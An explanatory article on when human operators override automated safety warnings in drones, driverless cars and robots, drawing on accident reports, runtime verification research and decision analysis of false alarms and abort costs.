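# Overriding automated safety warnings in autonomous vehicles and robots

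## What it means to override a machine's safety warning

Drones, driverless cars and other mobile robots carry software, called a verifier, that checks whether a mission is still safe. It compares the mission plan or live measurements with requirements that engineers wrote in advance, such as that the battery must always hold enough charge for the way back. A verifier that checks live data while the machine is operating is a runtime monitor. The verifier's verdict can be that the requirement is satisfied, that it is violated, that the answer is unknown, or that a violation has some probability. A verdict becomes a warning (also called an alarm or alert) when the system presents it to a person who should act on it. Many systems let that person continue despite the warning. An override is a person's decision to continue, or to make the machine continue, against a warning or an automatic safety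 action.

Suppose a drone is photographing four electricity towers. After the third, its battery will last another 9 minutes. The fourth tower would take 4 minutes and the flight home from there 6, so a warning appears on the operator's screen that the battery is predicted to run out before the drone gets home. The operator wants to finish because finishing later would require another trip for one tower, and the battery is only a minute short in a forecast that could easily be off by that much.

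### From measurement to record

The warning is the middle step in a process that starts with sensors. The drone measures the charge in its battery, the current it draws and its own position. The check uses these readings to forecast the remaining flight time as *sC*/*I*, where *s* is the fraction of charge left, *C* is the battery's capacity and *I* is the average current. A battery of 10 ampere-hours that is 30% full and supplies 20 amperes will last 0.3 × 10 / 20 = 0.15 hours, which is the 9 minutes in the example. The check then compares this figure with the time needed for the rest of the mission to produce its verdict.

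PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, makes nearly the same calculation. According to its manual page *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the software compares the remaining flight time with the time needed to return, including climb, descent and landing, and adds a safety margin. It calculates the return from the drone's current position, not from the next tower, so its message means that the drone should turn back now.

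After the verdict, PX4's response depends on its settings. On two of them it flies the drone home by itself, which is enforcement (the safety system acts instead of only warning). On all the others it shows the text "Low remaining flight time, return advised", and the operator decides what to do and gives a command. The drone acts on the command, and a log keeps the data, the messages and the commands. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, divides the human part of such a chain into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. It also calls for overseers to write down their reasons, so that somebody else can audit the decision later. A flight log without reasons shows that the operator flew on to the fourth tower, but not why.

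A warning can also fail before it reaches the display. If nobody has entered the battery's capacity, PX4 cannot estimate the remaining flight time for a battery that it measures itself, so its flight-time check neither brings the drone back nor warns the operator. A cruder check on the battery percentage still works, but an operator who sees no warning cannot tell whether the flight-time check passed or could not run.

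### Where a person can go against the check

The first chance to override a warning comes before takeoff. By default, PX4 will not start the motors when the battery is below a set level, but a user can disable this check by setting the level to zero. Operators can also choose to launch despite a bad forecast. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) describes a crew who launched 500 light-show drones over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour in July 2023. Thirteen minutes before the launch, they measured a ground wind of 7 metres per second with a handheld meter. The drones' limit was 8, and although no software warned the crew, the pilot remarked that the wind was likely to be stronger at show height.

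The night before, the same pilot had cut a test flight to a short hover because the wind was over the limit. On the night of the show, the port authority had closed the harbour for only 15 minutes, the client wanted an answer, and the company's new chief executive had travelled to watch. The copilot, who outranked the pilot in the company, said it was only gusting. The pilot launched without taking another wind reading.

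In flight, a person can dismiss the warning or cancel the automatic action that follows it. The drone maker DJI tells developers that its drones start a countdown when the battery holds only enough charge for the return. If the user cancels, no further prompt appears. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, AAIB (2026), lists a case from 1 December 2025 near Durham. A DJI drone was searching for a missing person at night when its low battery triggered an automatic return. The crew cancelled the return and flew on manually, and the drone hit a power line they had not seen. The entry draws mainly on the operator's own account, and the battery did not cause the crash. Still, the override kept the drone flying among obstacles in the dark for longer, a danger unrelated to the low-battery warning.

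A person can also switch the monitor off, or loosen it so that it seldom gives a warning. PX4 has a "disabled" setting for several of its checks. AAIB's *Freefly Systems Inc. Alta X* (2023) describes a pilot who was filming the Henley Royal Regatta in June 2022 with a 28 kg drone. The manufacturer had set the low-battery warning at 44 volts, and he had lowered it to 42 based on his own experience. This kind of override is made before the flight, perhaps weeks before, and applies to every flight afterwards.

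Finally, a person can release a stopped vehicle by giving it a wrong answer. Driverless cars can request remote assistance, in which a distant person provides information or advice while the car still drives itself. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a stopped Waymo car in Austin that sent a remote agent in Michigan a question about whether a school bus had its signals on. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

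### Unnoticed, misunderstood and late warnings

In many accidents that look like overrides, the operator never decided to continue despite a warning. Gaube and colleagues name three conditions for successful monitoring: the information must be available, the person must detect it, and the person must interpret it correctly. If any of these conditions is not met, the operator has not considered the warning and rejected it.

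In Melbourne, the wind readout in the corner of the ground station's screen reached 9.9 metres per second, well over the limit, within 20 seconds of the launch command. But the readout gave no alert, and neither the pilot nor the copilot knew that it existed. They did see error messages, since 85 drones were already reporting faults. All 20 errors whose type was legible on the screen meant "out of position", but neither crew member connected them with wind. The swarm moved out over the water as programmed and met gusts of more than twice the limit, and 427 of the 500 drones ended up in the harbour. The pilot had knowingly taken a risk by launching, but the crew failed to stop the show half a minute later because they did not realise that the wind was over the limit. Both told the ATSB that they would have stopped it if they had.

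A police drone flight over Poole in November 2020 went wrong when the pilot had to interpret the drone's warnings. According to AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022), one of the drone's two batteries lost its connection 24 seconds after takeoff. The manufacturer said the controller then displayed a message advising the pilot to land as soon as possible, but he remembered only a "Battery communication error". Messages stayed on the screen for a few seconds, without sound, while he needed to watch the drone. Two wind warnings followed. Both read "High Wind Velocity. Fly with caution", although the second meant that the wind had reached the manufacturer's limit. Because of the lost battery, the software had also restricted how far the drone could tilt, and therefore its speed. Neither the pilot nor the police force knew about this restriction. The drone could not make headway against the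 wind, drifted out of sight and came down on the balcony of a house.

At Henley, the pilot turned the drone back towards its pontoon as soon as the warning sounded at 42 volts. The drone was almost overhead when it stopped responding, and it fell about 50 metres onto a boat with six people aboard, injuring nobody. The pilot had overridden the warning earlier by changing its threshold, so it sounded too late for obeying it to help. A person watching only the last seconds would have missed the override and seen a prompt, correct response to a warning.

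These cases call for different remedies. The ATSB recommended an active wind alert, which would have helped a crew willing to stop. It would do little for the operator at the fourth tower, who has read and understood the message and wants to go on.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers often describe how a person and a machine divide work in terms of a loop, the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends this arrangement when decisions are far apart in time, as in planning a trajectory. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and may step in. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) reports that for small drones on emergency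 missions, stepping in typically means making a new plan, overriding a decision, reverting permissions or temporarily taking control, and that the interface has to leave the operator time to do it. The literature on weapons uses the same terms. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), a machine with a human in the loop uses force only on a human command, and a human on the loop can override what the machine does.

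For the inspection drone, the practical difference is what happens if the operator does nothing. With a human in the loop, the drone hovers beside the third tower, using battery, until the operator approves the next leg. With a human on the loop, one design flies home unless the operator cancels. Another continues to the fourth tower unless the operator calls it back, so it risks running out of battery if the operator misses the warning. In this second design, the flight path is also the same whether the operator never saw the warning or deliberately rejected it.

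By default, PX4 holds the vehicle in position for a set number of seconds before most of its automatic safety actions, so that the user has time to notice and override them. To override, the user generally has to switch flight modes. Pushing the control sticks, which a startled pilot might well do, has no effect during the pause.

*Humanwashing* (2026) argues that describing people as in, on or next to a loop tells a reader little about what control they really have, though it grants that "on the loop" usually means a human could intervene but need not. The objection has force, since "on the loop" covers both of the drones just described. Being in the loop doesn't guarantee much control either. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* quotes a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which pointed out that an operator who approves every recommended strike by reflex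 exercises little, if any, judgment.

### Errors on both sides

A warning system can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that is absent, as when the drone would have reached home from the fourth tower despite the warning. A miss is a danger that triggers no warning, as when the battery dies on the way back and no message has appeared. A nuisance alert is a correct warning that the operator did not need, such as a message that appears after the drone has already turned for home.

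People respond both to warnings and to their absence. Compliance means doing what a warning asks when it sounds, here by turning back. Reliance means taking no precautions while no warning sounds, for instance by not checking the battery gauge because no message has appeared. One can occur without the other. An operator who no longer believes the alarm may ignore it and still not check the gauge.

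Compliance also makes false alarms hard to count. If the operator turns back at the third tower, nobody finds out for certain whether the fourth was within reach, so it is hard to tell from ordinary flights what share of warnings are true (their positive predictive value).

This uncertainty would matter less if either the person or the verifier had all the facts. The person may know that a colleague with a van is standing under the fourth tower, so the drone does not need to fly home, while the software has no information about the van. The verifier may have data that the person lacks, such as a rising current draw caused by a wind that nobody on the ground can feel. A disagreement between them does not, on its own, show which one is missing something.

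The pilot of the Henley drone had some reason to change the default warning setting. The manufacturer told the AAIB that 44 volts suited an aircraft near its maximum weight and was conservative for lighter ones. It knew of operators who flew the drone without a payload, at 10.4 kg, for about 15 minutes after the voltage had dropped to 44, so for them the default warning came very early. But the pilot's drone carried a camera and weighed nearly three times as much, and the manufacturer had published no performance data for voltages below 44. He had 831 hours of flying experience, 18 of them on this type. He had meant to change the batteries after every third flight, but this was the sixth. The AAIB concluded that he might have landed safely with the original setting.

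Judging by one survey, developers have mostly left such disagreements for the person to settle. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports how systems handle violations and errors in the behaviour of their autonomous components. The most common response was notifying a human operator (30%), followed by handing control to the operator (20%), autonomous action (16%), adapting the mission autonomously (14%) and treating the event like a system failure (14%). The system took control away from the operator in only 3% of answers.

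Only 34 people answered this question, between April and June 2019, so the data are older than the publication date suggests. Space was the largest field in the survey, with 40% of respondents, against 9% for the car industry, so the figures are weak evidence about driverless cars. Respondents could choose several answers, yet the percentages add up to roughly 100, which suggests that they are shares of all answers given, not of people. The order of the responses is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

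Survey respondents also reported what had made autonomous components difficult to develop, deploy and use. System complexity was a moderate or major difficulty for 67% of the components, and human-computer interaction for only 9%. The operators in Poole and Melbourne had trouble with human-computer interaction, involving a warning that vanished in seconds and a wind readout that nobody had told them about.

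## What the verifier checks and what it reports

The battery check in the drone example needs only a forecast and a comparison. Other verifiers calculate how a whole mission will probably go before the robot leaves, or monitor many signals while it is moving. All of them depend on a model of the machine and its surroundings, and on a requirement that somebody wrote. Many false alarms and misses come from errors in the model or the requirement.

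### Predicting success before launch

*Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments*, by Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, describes VIPARS, a verifier from Fordham University and Georgia Tech. It is meant for missions where the robot has to succeed the first time, such as searching a building for a biological hazard. The designer draws the mission on a screen as a chain of behaviours, such as driving to a point or turning, and the triggers that end them. VIPARS takes this control program as its first input. The designer then picks models of the robot, its sensors and the environment from a library, and sets success criteria, such as passing within 0.1 metres of every waypoint and finishing in under 100 seconds.

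VIPARS combines the program and the models into one loop. In each cycle the program sends a command, the modelled robot moves, and the modelled sensors return new readings. Nobody can predict the movement exactly, so the position is a random variable, a quantity described by the probabilities of its possible values. For each time step *t*, the software works out

P(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*ₜ, *u*ₜ),

the probability of each next position *x*ₜ₊₁, given the present position *x*ₜ and the command *u*ₜ. It then uses the result as the starting point for the next step. Statisticians call such a chain of dependent random variables a dynamic Bayesian network.

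Uncertainty about a robot's position grows as it moves. If a robot drives straight ahead in 25 steps of 1 metre, and each step has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, it covers 25 metres on average. The variances of the steps add up to 25 × 0.01 = 0.25, so the standard deviation of the total distance is 0.5 metres. The robot has a 68% chance of stopping within 0.5 metres of its target and a 99.7% chance of stopping within 1.5 metres. VIPARS does the same kind of calculation in two dimensions, with errors that the researchers measured on real robots.

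Obstacles complicate the calculation. If a bin may be in the corridor, some of the robot's possible positions are close enough for it to detect the bin and swerve, while from the others it drives straight on. VIPARS labels the two groups of positions so that it applies the swerve only to the first. The number of groups multiplies with every step, so the software keeps only the ten most probable. Lyons and colleagues list this pruning and inaccurate calibration among the possible causes of wrong predictions.

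The verifier plots the probability of success against the time limit and against the permitted distance from the goal. Each graph has a region where the predicted probability is 0, a region where it is 1, and a region between them labelled "Uncertain". The researchers compared the predictions with 100 runs of a two-robot mission and 50 runs of each of two single-robot missions. In the two-robot mission, predictions outside the uncertain region were off by about 0.01. Inside that region they could be badly wrong. For one single-robot mission with a time limit of 415 seconds, VIPARS predicted a success probability of 0.18, but the robot succeeded in 76% of the runs.

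A small error in the model can cause a gap like that. Suppose the robot's finishing times have a standard deviation of 5 seconds. If the modelled robot is 8 seconds slower than the real one, about 2% of the mission time, the verifier will predict an 18% chance of finishing in time when the true chance is 76%. With a limit of 450 seconds, the same error would make no visible difference because both robots would almost always finish in time. Predictions are least reliable in the middle of the graph because the curve is steep there. An operator who gets a result of 0.18 learns little more than that the mission is near the boundary between failure and success. Lyons and colleagues advise against running missions in this region and suggest changing the speed limits, the sensors or the robot instead.

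A small change to a mission can also change a prediction of 0. For one of the single-robot missions, the researchers checked a version in which the robot estimated its position only from its own movement, without comparing laser readings with a map. VIPARS predicted a collision every time, but when they moved the last waypoints by 15 centimetres, it predicted that the mission could succeed. They did not run this version on a real robot.

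### Checking live data

Before launch, a verifier can only use expected conditions, whereas a runtime monitor uses live measurements. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes a NASA project to add such monitors to ICAROUS, the agency's software for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. The paper's example is a rule that a drone in flight must stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from any other aircraft.

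An engineer types the rule into a tool called FRET, which accepts only a restricted form of English. The sentence has fixed places for the flight mode in which the rule applies, any further condition, the component concerned, the timing and what must be true. FRET translates it into temporal logic, a notation for statements about time such as "always" and "since". Another tool, Copilot, turns this formula into a small program whose memory use and running time are predictable. The program runs inside ICAROUS and alerts the operator to a violation so that they can return the aircraft to a safe state.

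The project was unfinished in 2020. One practical difficulty was that new requirements meant generating new monitors and reinstalling the software, whereas operators usually change only the settings of ICAROUS between flights.

The German Aerospace Center and Saarland University wrote their monitors in a different language, Lola, described in *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, 2018). Lola treats every signal as a stream, a sequence with one value per time step. Equations calculate new streams from the incoming ones, and a trigger produces a message when a condition becomes true. One monitor checks the drone's position data, which arrive 50 times a second. It multiplies the measured speed by the time since the last reading to calculate how far the drone should have moved. If the distance between the two satellite positions exceeds that by more than 1 metre,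 the monitor reports an invalid GPS signal.

The engineer also chooses how often a message appears. A Lola trigger can repeat it for as long as the condition holds, show it once, or show it whenever the condition changes. The German team's fuel and power warnings appear once for each threshold. This avoids repeated nuisance alerts, but an operator who is looking elsewhere gets no second message until the next threshold. The pilot in Poole, whose messages disappeared after a few seconds, would have had the same problem with these warnings.

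### One requirement, step by step

The requirement for the inspection drone could be: "While the drone is flying, the energy it is predicted to have left on arriving home must always be above the reserve." As a formula this is

G (flying → *q* − *I* × *h*/60 > *R*).

G means "at every moment" and the arrow means "if … then". *q* is the charge left in the battery in ampere-hours (Ah), used here as the measure of energy. *I* is the average current in amperes, *h* is the flight time home in minutes, and *R* is the reserve, set here at 0.5 Ah, or 5% of the battery. In this example, which uses invented data, the operator has ignored the first warning and the drone is flying from the third tower to the fourth.

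| Minutes since leaving the third tower | Charge left | Current | Flight time home | Predicted charge at home | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 Ah | 20 A | 5.0 min | 1.33 Ah | satisfied so far |
| 1 | 2.67 Ah | 20 A | 5.5 min | 0.83 Ah | satisfied so far |
| 2 | 2.33 Ah | 20 A | 6.0 min | 0.33 Ah | violated |

In the last line, the flight home would use 20 × 6/60 = 2 Ah and leave 0.33 Ah, which is less than the reserve. If the drone turned back now, it could still get home with enough charge for one more minute of flight. "Violated" means that the forecast charge has fallen below the reserve, and the drone won't necessarily crash.

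The verdict in the first two lines is provisional, because an "always" requirement can fail at any moment until the drone has landed. A violation is final for that flight. In *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schirmer (2025) notes that a monitor working on live data must wait for enough evidence before giving a final verdict. He also distinguishes qualitative verdicts, which show only whether the requirement holds, from quantitative ones, which also show by how much. In the last line, the quantitative verdict would be 0.17 Ah below the reserve.

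The verifier can also report its verdict as a probability. The full plan takes 10 minutes, and the battery is forecast to last 9. If the standard deviation of the forecast is one minute, the drone has a 16% chance of getting home after photographing the fourth tower. The operator is right that the forecast could easily be a minute out, but the drone would still probably run out of battery before it got home.

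This monitor reacts two minutes after the drone has left the third tower because it only checks whether the drone could turn back now. A monitor that included the rest of the plan would calculate 3.00 − 20 × 10/60 = −0.33 Ah at minute 0 and warn the operator before the drone set off.

### Monitors for the whole mission

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tests this kind of forward-looking check on a simulated car that must pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal on limited fuel. The car receives faulty commands that could ruin the mission even without causing a collision, for example by making it skip a checkpoint. A monitor simulates each command a few steps ahead. If any predicted state is unsafe or makes the mission impossible to complete, the monitor rejects the command, and a simpler controller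 slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

Each method went through 108 runs with faults. The new monitor detected that the mission had become infeasible in 59% of them, and the monitors that checked only driving safety never did. The car completed 44% of its missions without a monitor and 73% with the new one. Some of the other 41% of runs were not missed detections, since the faults did not always make the mission infeasible.

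Much of the benefit came from forecasting. A monitor that checked only the mission's current state detected problems in 41% of the runs, but the car still completed only 44% of its missions because the monitor often reacted too late. The researchers also analysed 30 failed runs with the forecasting monitor. In all of them, the fallback controller stepped in but failed to save the mission, and late or missing detection contributed to only 9 of the failures.

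To count false alarms, Tsai and Hariri ran the car without faults and measured the share of feasible commands that the monitor rejected. It was 1% when the monitor looked one step ahead, 2% for two steps, 8% for four, 11% for six and 2% for eight. The share rose with forecast length up to six steps, as expected. The drop at eight is hard to interpret because the success rates in these runs are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six runs per setting. Even small percentages add up when a monitor checks one command after another. At four steps, the setting the researchers preferred, the fallback controller took control an average of 1.5 times per run without faults.

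A mission can also break a rule even when no single vehicle does. Suppose each of several drones may enter a zone, but only two may be there at once. If three enter, each drone's own monitor correctly reports that its drone has broken no rule. Only a monitor that receives reports from all the drones can detect that too many are in the zone. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) simulated this case and several others in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*.

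Such a monitor depends on radio messages. If one drone's report is lost, a simple central monitor counts only two drones and reports no violation. Kekatos and colleagues therefore have their monitor judge separately whether a rule was broken and whether the data are complete. The monitor detects lost reports from gaps in their numbering and uses a clock to detect when a drone has gone silent. If the reports that arrived prove a violation, the monitor reports it even if others are missing. If they show no violation but some are missing, the verdict is "unknown". Treating the two cases differently makes sense for rules where further reports cannot undo a violation.

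The main simulated mission broke three such group rules. The researchers ran it once without communication faults, once with a lost report and once with a silenced vehicle. Across the three runs, the simple central monitor gave three false all-clears and the new one gave none. In the zone example, the simple monitor gave two and the new one again gave none. These were scripted simulations designed to test the logic, so they do not predict how often real swarms would produce such errors. For the violations that the simple monitor missed, the new one returned "unknown" rather than detecting them, so a supervisor would at least know not to rely on the silence. It would also help if PX4's flight-time check returned "unknown" when nobody has entered the battery's capacity.

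The monitor also needs a time limit after which it reports a drone as silent, and this limit can cause its own false alarms. In 300 simulated missions with irregular radio delays, a 2-second limit produced about 2.9 false reports of silence per mission, and a 5-second limit produced about 0.5. A 10-second limit produced none, but the monitor then took about 9 seconds to detect a drone that had actually gone silent.

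### Where false alarms and misses come from

A wrong model can cause either error. The formula for the inspection drone assumes that the flight home will draw the same current as the flight so far. If the drone flew out with a tailwind at a steady ground speed, the return will draw more current, so the forecast is too optimistic and the warning comes late or not at all. If it flew out into a headwind, the formula produces false alarms.

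The requirement itself may be badly written. Dutle and colleagues describe the separation setting in one sentence as 250 feet horizontally *and* 50 feet vertically, but write the requirement with *or*. Another aircraft passing 1,000 feet directly overhead would violate the *and* version but not the *or* version, so even a monitor that implemented the *and* version perfectly would give a false alarm. Schirmer applied a tool that checks requirements to existing aviation specifications, and it found critical errors that nobody had noticed.

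Engineers often set a cautious threshold because they prefer false alarms to misses. Suppose again that the drone's forecast has a standard deviation of one minute of flight, or 0.33 Ah. With a reserve of 0.5 Ah, a flight that would get home with 0.4 Ah left has a 62% chance of triggering a warning, and a flight that would end 0.2 Ah short has a 2% chance of not triggering one. If the operator sets the reserve to zero, the chance of a false alarm falls to 12% and the chance of a miss rises to 27%. The pilot at Henley made this kind of trade-off when he lowered his warning threshold.

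A forecast becomes less certain with every step. For the robot whose forecast was uncertain by 0.5 metres after 25 steps, the uncertainty would be 1 metre after 100, and the effect of a constant error, such as a wrong wind speed, grows faster. Shorter forecasts are more accurate but leave less time to react. With faulty commands, Tsai and Hariri's car completed 52% of its missions when the monitor looked one step ahead and 72% when it looked four steps ahead.

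Finally, the monitor may receive bad measurements. A faulty battery sensor can set off an alarm on a full battery or hide an empty one. A second check on the sensor catches only the faults it was designed for. The German GPS monitor, for example, catches a sudden jump of several metres but would miss a drift of half a metre per reading, because each step would stay below the 1-metre limit. After one second of this drift, the drone would be 25 metres from where its software placed it.

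### What a proof leaves out

Some verifiers go further than a forecast and give a formal proof, which shows mathematically that every possible run of a model meets the requirement. A proof is stronger than any number of tests, but it applies only to the model, and Dutle and colleagues point out that the real system may not have the proven properties if the model is inaccurate. A runtime monitor checks the real system, but only during the current run.

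*Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, by Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues, gives an example of a proven plan that can fail without anyone noticing. A drone searches an area for a missing person, following a plan that software has constructed to guarantee success. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the photograph taken in each zone covers the whole zone. If a gust tilts the drone as it takes a photograph, the picture misses a strip of ground. The plan still counts the zone as searched, and the rescuers may conclude that nobody is there. The researchers call this a silent mission failure. The proof is still correct, because it only shows that the search succeeds if the assumptions are true.

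The proposed remedy is to monitor the assumptions. While the camera is taking a picture, a Lola monitor checks that the drone is within 1 metre of its target point and tilted by less than about 3 degrees in either direction. These limits are also estimates of what is good enough. At a height of 50 metres, a 3-degree tilt moves the centre of the picture by about 2.6 metres.

The strongest legitimate reason to override a warning is therefore knowing that one of its assumptions is false. The drone's energy requirement assumes a flight home. If the drone lands at the colleague's van under the fourth tower instead, the same formula predicts that it will arrive with 3.00 − 20 × 4/60 = 1.67 Ah, more than three times the reserve. The operator can then reject the warning without disputing the measurements or the arithmetic. The same reasoning can justify stopping a mission that the verifier has approved,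 for instance when a crane has appeared on a route that the model treats as clear. Knowing only that forecasts are sometimes wrong is a much weaker reason, because the battery may just as well run out sooner than predicted.

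## When continuing is the better decision

Turning back can be right even when most of a monitor's warnings are false. The decision depends on how likely the danger is once a warning has appeared, and on how bad it would be to continue into real danger or to turn back needlessly. An operator can estimate these at least roughly, and sometimes continuing is the better choice.

### How many warnings are true

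Suppose a drone's battery monitor shows only a warning light, not the forecast behind it. One flight in a hundred is dangerous (the base rate), meaning the drone would run out of battery if it carried on. The light comes on in 95% of dangerous flights (the hit rate) and 5% of safe flights (the false-alarm rate). These figures are invented.

In 10,000 flights, 100 are dangerous, and 95 of those trigger the light. The other 9,900 are safe, but 5% of them, or 495, trigger it too. Of the 590 warnings, only 95 are true, so the positive predictive value is 16%. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, define this value as the number of hits divided by hits and false alarms together. With hit rate *h*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, it is

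PPV = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The same monitor gives very different results when the base rate changes:

| Dangerous flights | True warnings per 10,000 flights | False warnings per 10,000 flights | Share of warnings that are true | Chance of danger when the light is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% | 0.6% |

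Cars have the same problem. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) point out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn of collisions that were not going to happen. For half of the drone's warnings to be true at a base rate of 1%, engineers would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1% without lowering its hit rate.

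The operator also has to use the right base rate for the conditions. A fleet could average danger on 1% of flights if it flies in strong wind one day in eleven, with danger on 10% of flights on windy days and 0.1% on calm days. When the same warning light comes on, the chance of danger would then be 68% on a windy day and 2% on a calm one.

### Obeying a warning that is probably false

Suppose that aborting the flight costs 5,000, mostly for a second trip, that losing the drone costs 100,000, and that aborting always prevents the loss. Aborting then costs 5,000 whether or not the warning is true, while continuing costs 100,000 × *p* on average, where *p* is the probability of losing the drone if the flight continues. The two costs are equal at *p* = 5%, so the operator should continue only if *p* is lower.

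At the 1% base rate, a warning has a 16% chance (*p*) of being correct, and continuing after one costs about 16,100 on average. The operator should therefore turn back, even though 84% of such warnings are false. Obeying all 590 warnings costs 2.95 million, nearly 2.5 million of it for unnecessary aborts, while ignoring them all costs 9.5 million.

Doctors use the same reasoning when they treat a patient who probably does not have the disease. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. For the drone, *B* is the 95,000 saved by a necessary abort and *H* is the 5,000 lost to an unnecessary one, which again gives 5%.

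If the light is the operator's only information, every warning is equally likely to be correct, so the best response is the same every time. Manzey and colleagues note that a rational operator without other information would respond either to all alarms or to none. Obeying a random half of the 590 warnings would cost about 6.2 million, more than twice as much as obeying them all.

The 5% threshold is correct only if aborting always saves the drone. If turning back saved it only half the time, the threshold would be 10%. Sun, Hu and Ye (2025), in *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring*, analyse machines such as drones and ambulances, which can also fail during an abort. In their model, a machine is normal, defective or failed, and imperfect sensors give only indirect evidence of a defect. They prove that beyond a certain point in the mission,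 aborting is never worthwhile. Before that point, in the simplest version of the model, aborting is best only when the probability of a defect is within a certain range. The top of this range is below 100%, so even a confirmed defect does not always justify an abort.

Suppose one of the inspection drone's motors has a defect that gives it a 2% chance of failing in each minute of flight. Flying home from the third tower takes 5 minutes, while photographing the fourth tower and landing at the colleague's van takes 4. The motor has a 9.6% chance of failing on the way home and a 7.8% chance if the drone finishes the job, so continuing is safer as well as more useful.

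### Adding the operator's own evidence

Suppose the operator of the drone with the warning light measures the wind with a separate instrument and gets a calm reading. Headwinds cause many real battery emergencies, so among flights with a warning, a calm reading is five times as likely when the drone is safe as when it is in danger.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the ratio of dangerous cases to safe ones. After the warning, the odds are 95 to 495. The reading multiplies the safe side by five, which makes the odds 95 to 2,475, a 3.7% probability of danger. Continuing then costs 3,700 on average and turning back still costs 5,000, so continuing is the better decision.

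The reading has to be at least 3.6 times as likely on a safe flight as on a dangerous one to bring the probability of danger below 5%. If 10% of flights are dangerous, even a reading five times as likely on a safe flight lowers the probability only from 68% to 30%, and the operator should turn back. An operator who has already used the calm weather to choose a lower base rate should not count it again.

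The same mistake occurs when the operator's evidence comes from a sensor the monitor has already used. Suppose the monitor based its warning on the drone's wind estimate, and the operator then looks up that estimate on the screen. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate already include the estimate's contribution, so the probability stays at 16%. An operator who applies the factor of five anyway will believe that continuing costs 3,700 on average, when it costs 16,100.

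If the warning light doesn't show the size of the problem, looking at the screen can still help a little, because a forecast just outside the limit is more likely to be a false alarm than one far outside it. But if the sensor is faulty, the light and the number on the screen will both be wrong.

Multiplying the failure rates of two checks can underestimate how often both fail if they share a source of error. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) model a car whose computer judges whether the traffic is dangerous and whether the driver is already reacting. They multiply the probabilities of the two judgements, explicitly assuming that the two functions fail independently. Two independent checks that each fail 5% of the time will both fail in 0.25% of cases. If both rely on the same dirty camera, they could fail together in up to 5% of cases.

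Even a separate instrument may measure the wrong thing. The Melbourne crew's handheld meter, for example, measured the wind only at ground level.

### What a cross-check is worth

The operator can calculate the value of a cross-check, such as the wind reading, before making it. Suppose the reading is calm on 80% of the safe flights with a warning and on 16% of the dangerous ones, again a factor of five. Out of 590 warnings, about 411 will then come with a calm reading, and 15 of those warnings will be true. If the operator continues on those 411 flights and turns back on the other 179, the average cost per warning falls from 5,000 to about 4,100, so the reading is worth taking if it costs less than about 900.

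A check is useful only if its result could change the decision. Tsalatsanis and colleagues describe two probability thresholds for a medical test. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, and should treat without testing above the upper one. If the wind reading costs 500, the drone's thresholds are about 2% and 18%. A warning on a windy day puts the probability of danger at 68%, so the operator should turn back at once. Even a calm reading would leave that probability far above 5%.

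The main drawback of checking a warning is often the time it takes. If the inspection drone leaves the third tower immediately, it will get home with 1.33 Ah left, and its reserve is 0.5 Ah. Hovering at 20 amperes uses 0.33 Ah per minute, so after two and a half minutes of checking, even a direct flight home would cut into the reserve. Checking also keeps the operator from other tasks, as Manzey and colleagues note. Designers face a similar trade-off, which Inagaki and Sheridan describe for collision warnings. A computer that collects more data before warning may give fewer false alarms, but it leaves the person less time to react.

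The time available varies widely between machines. Inagaki's *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005) gives 20 to 30 seconds for an aircraft's most urgent ground-collision warning and a few seconds for a car's collision warning.

### Who should decide on the runway

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, analysed the decision a pilot faces when an alarm indicates an engine failure as an airliner accelerates along the runway. The pilot has hardly any time to cross-check the alarm. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. Above V1, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing, because the remaining runway may be too short for stopping, while the aircraft can still climb with one engine out. SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff* describes an exception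 for an aircraft that turns out to be unable to get airborne, which has to stop even if it will probably run off the end of the runway.

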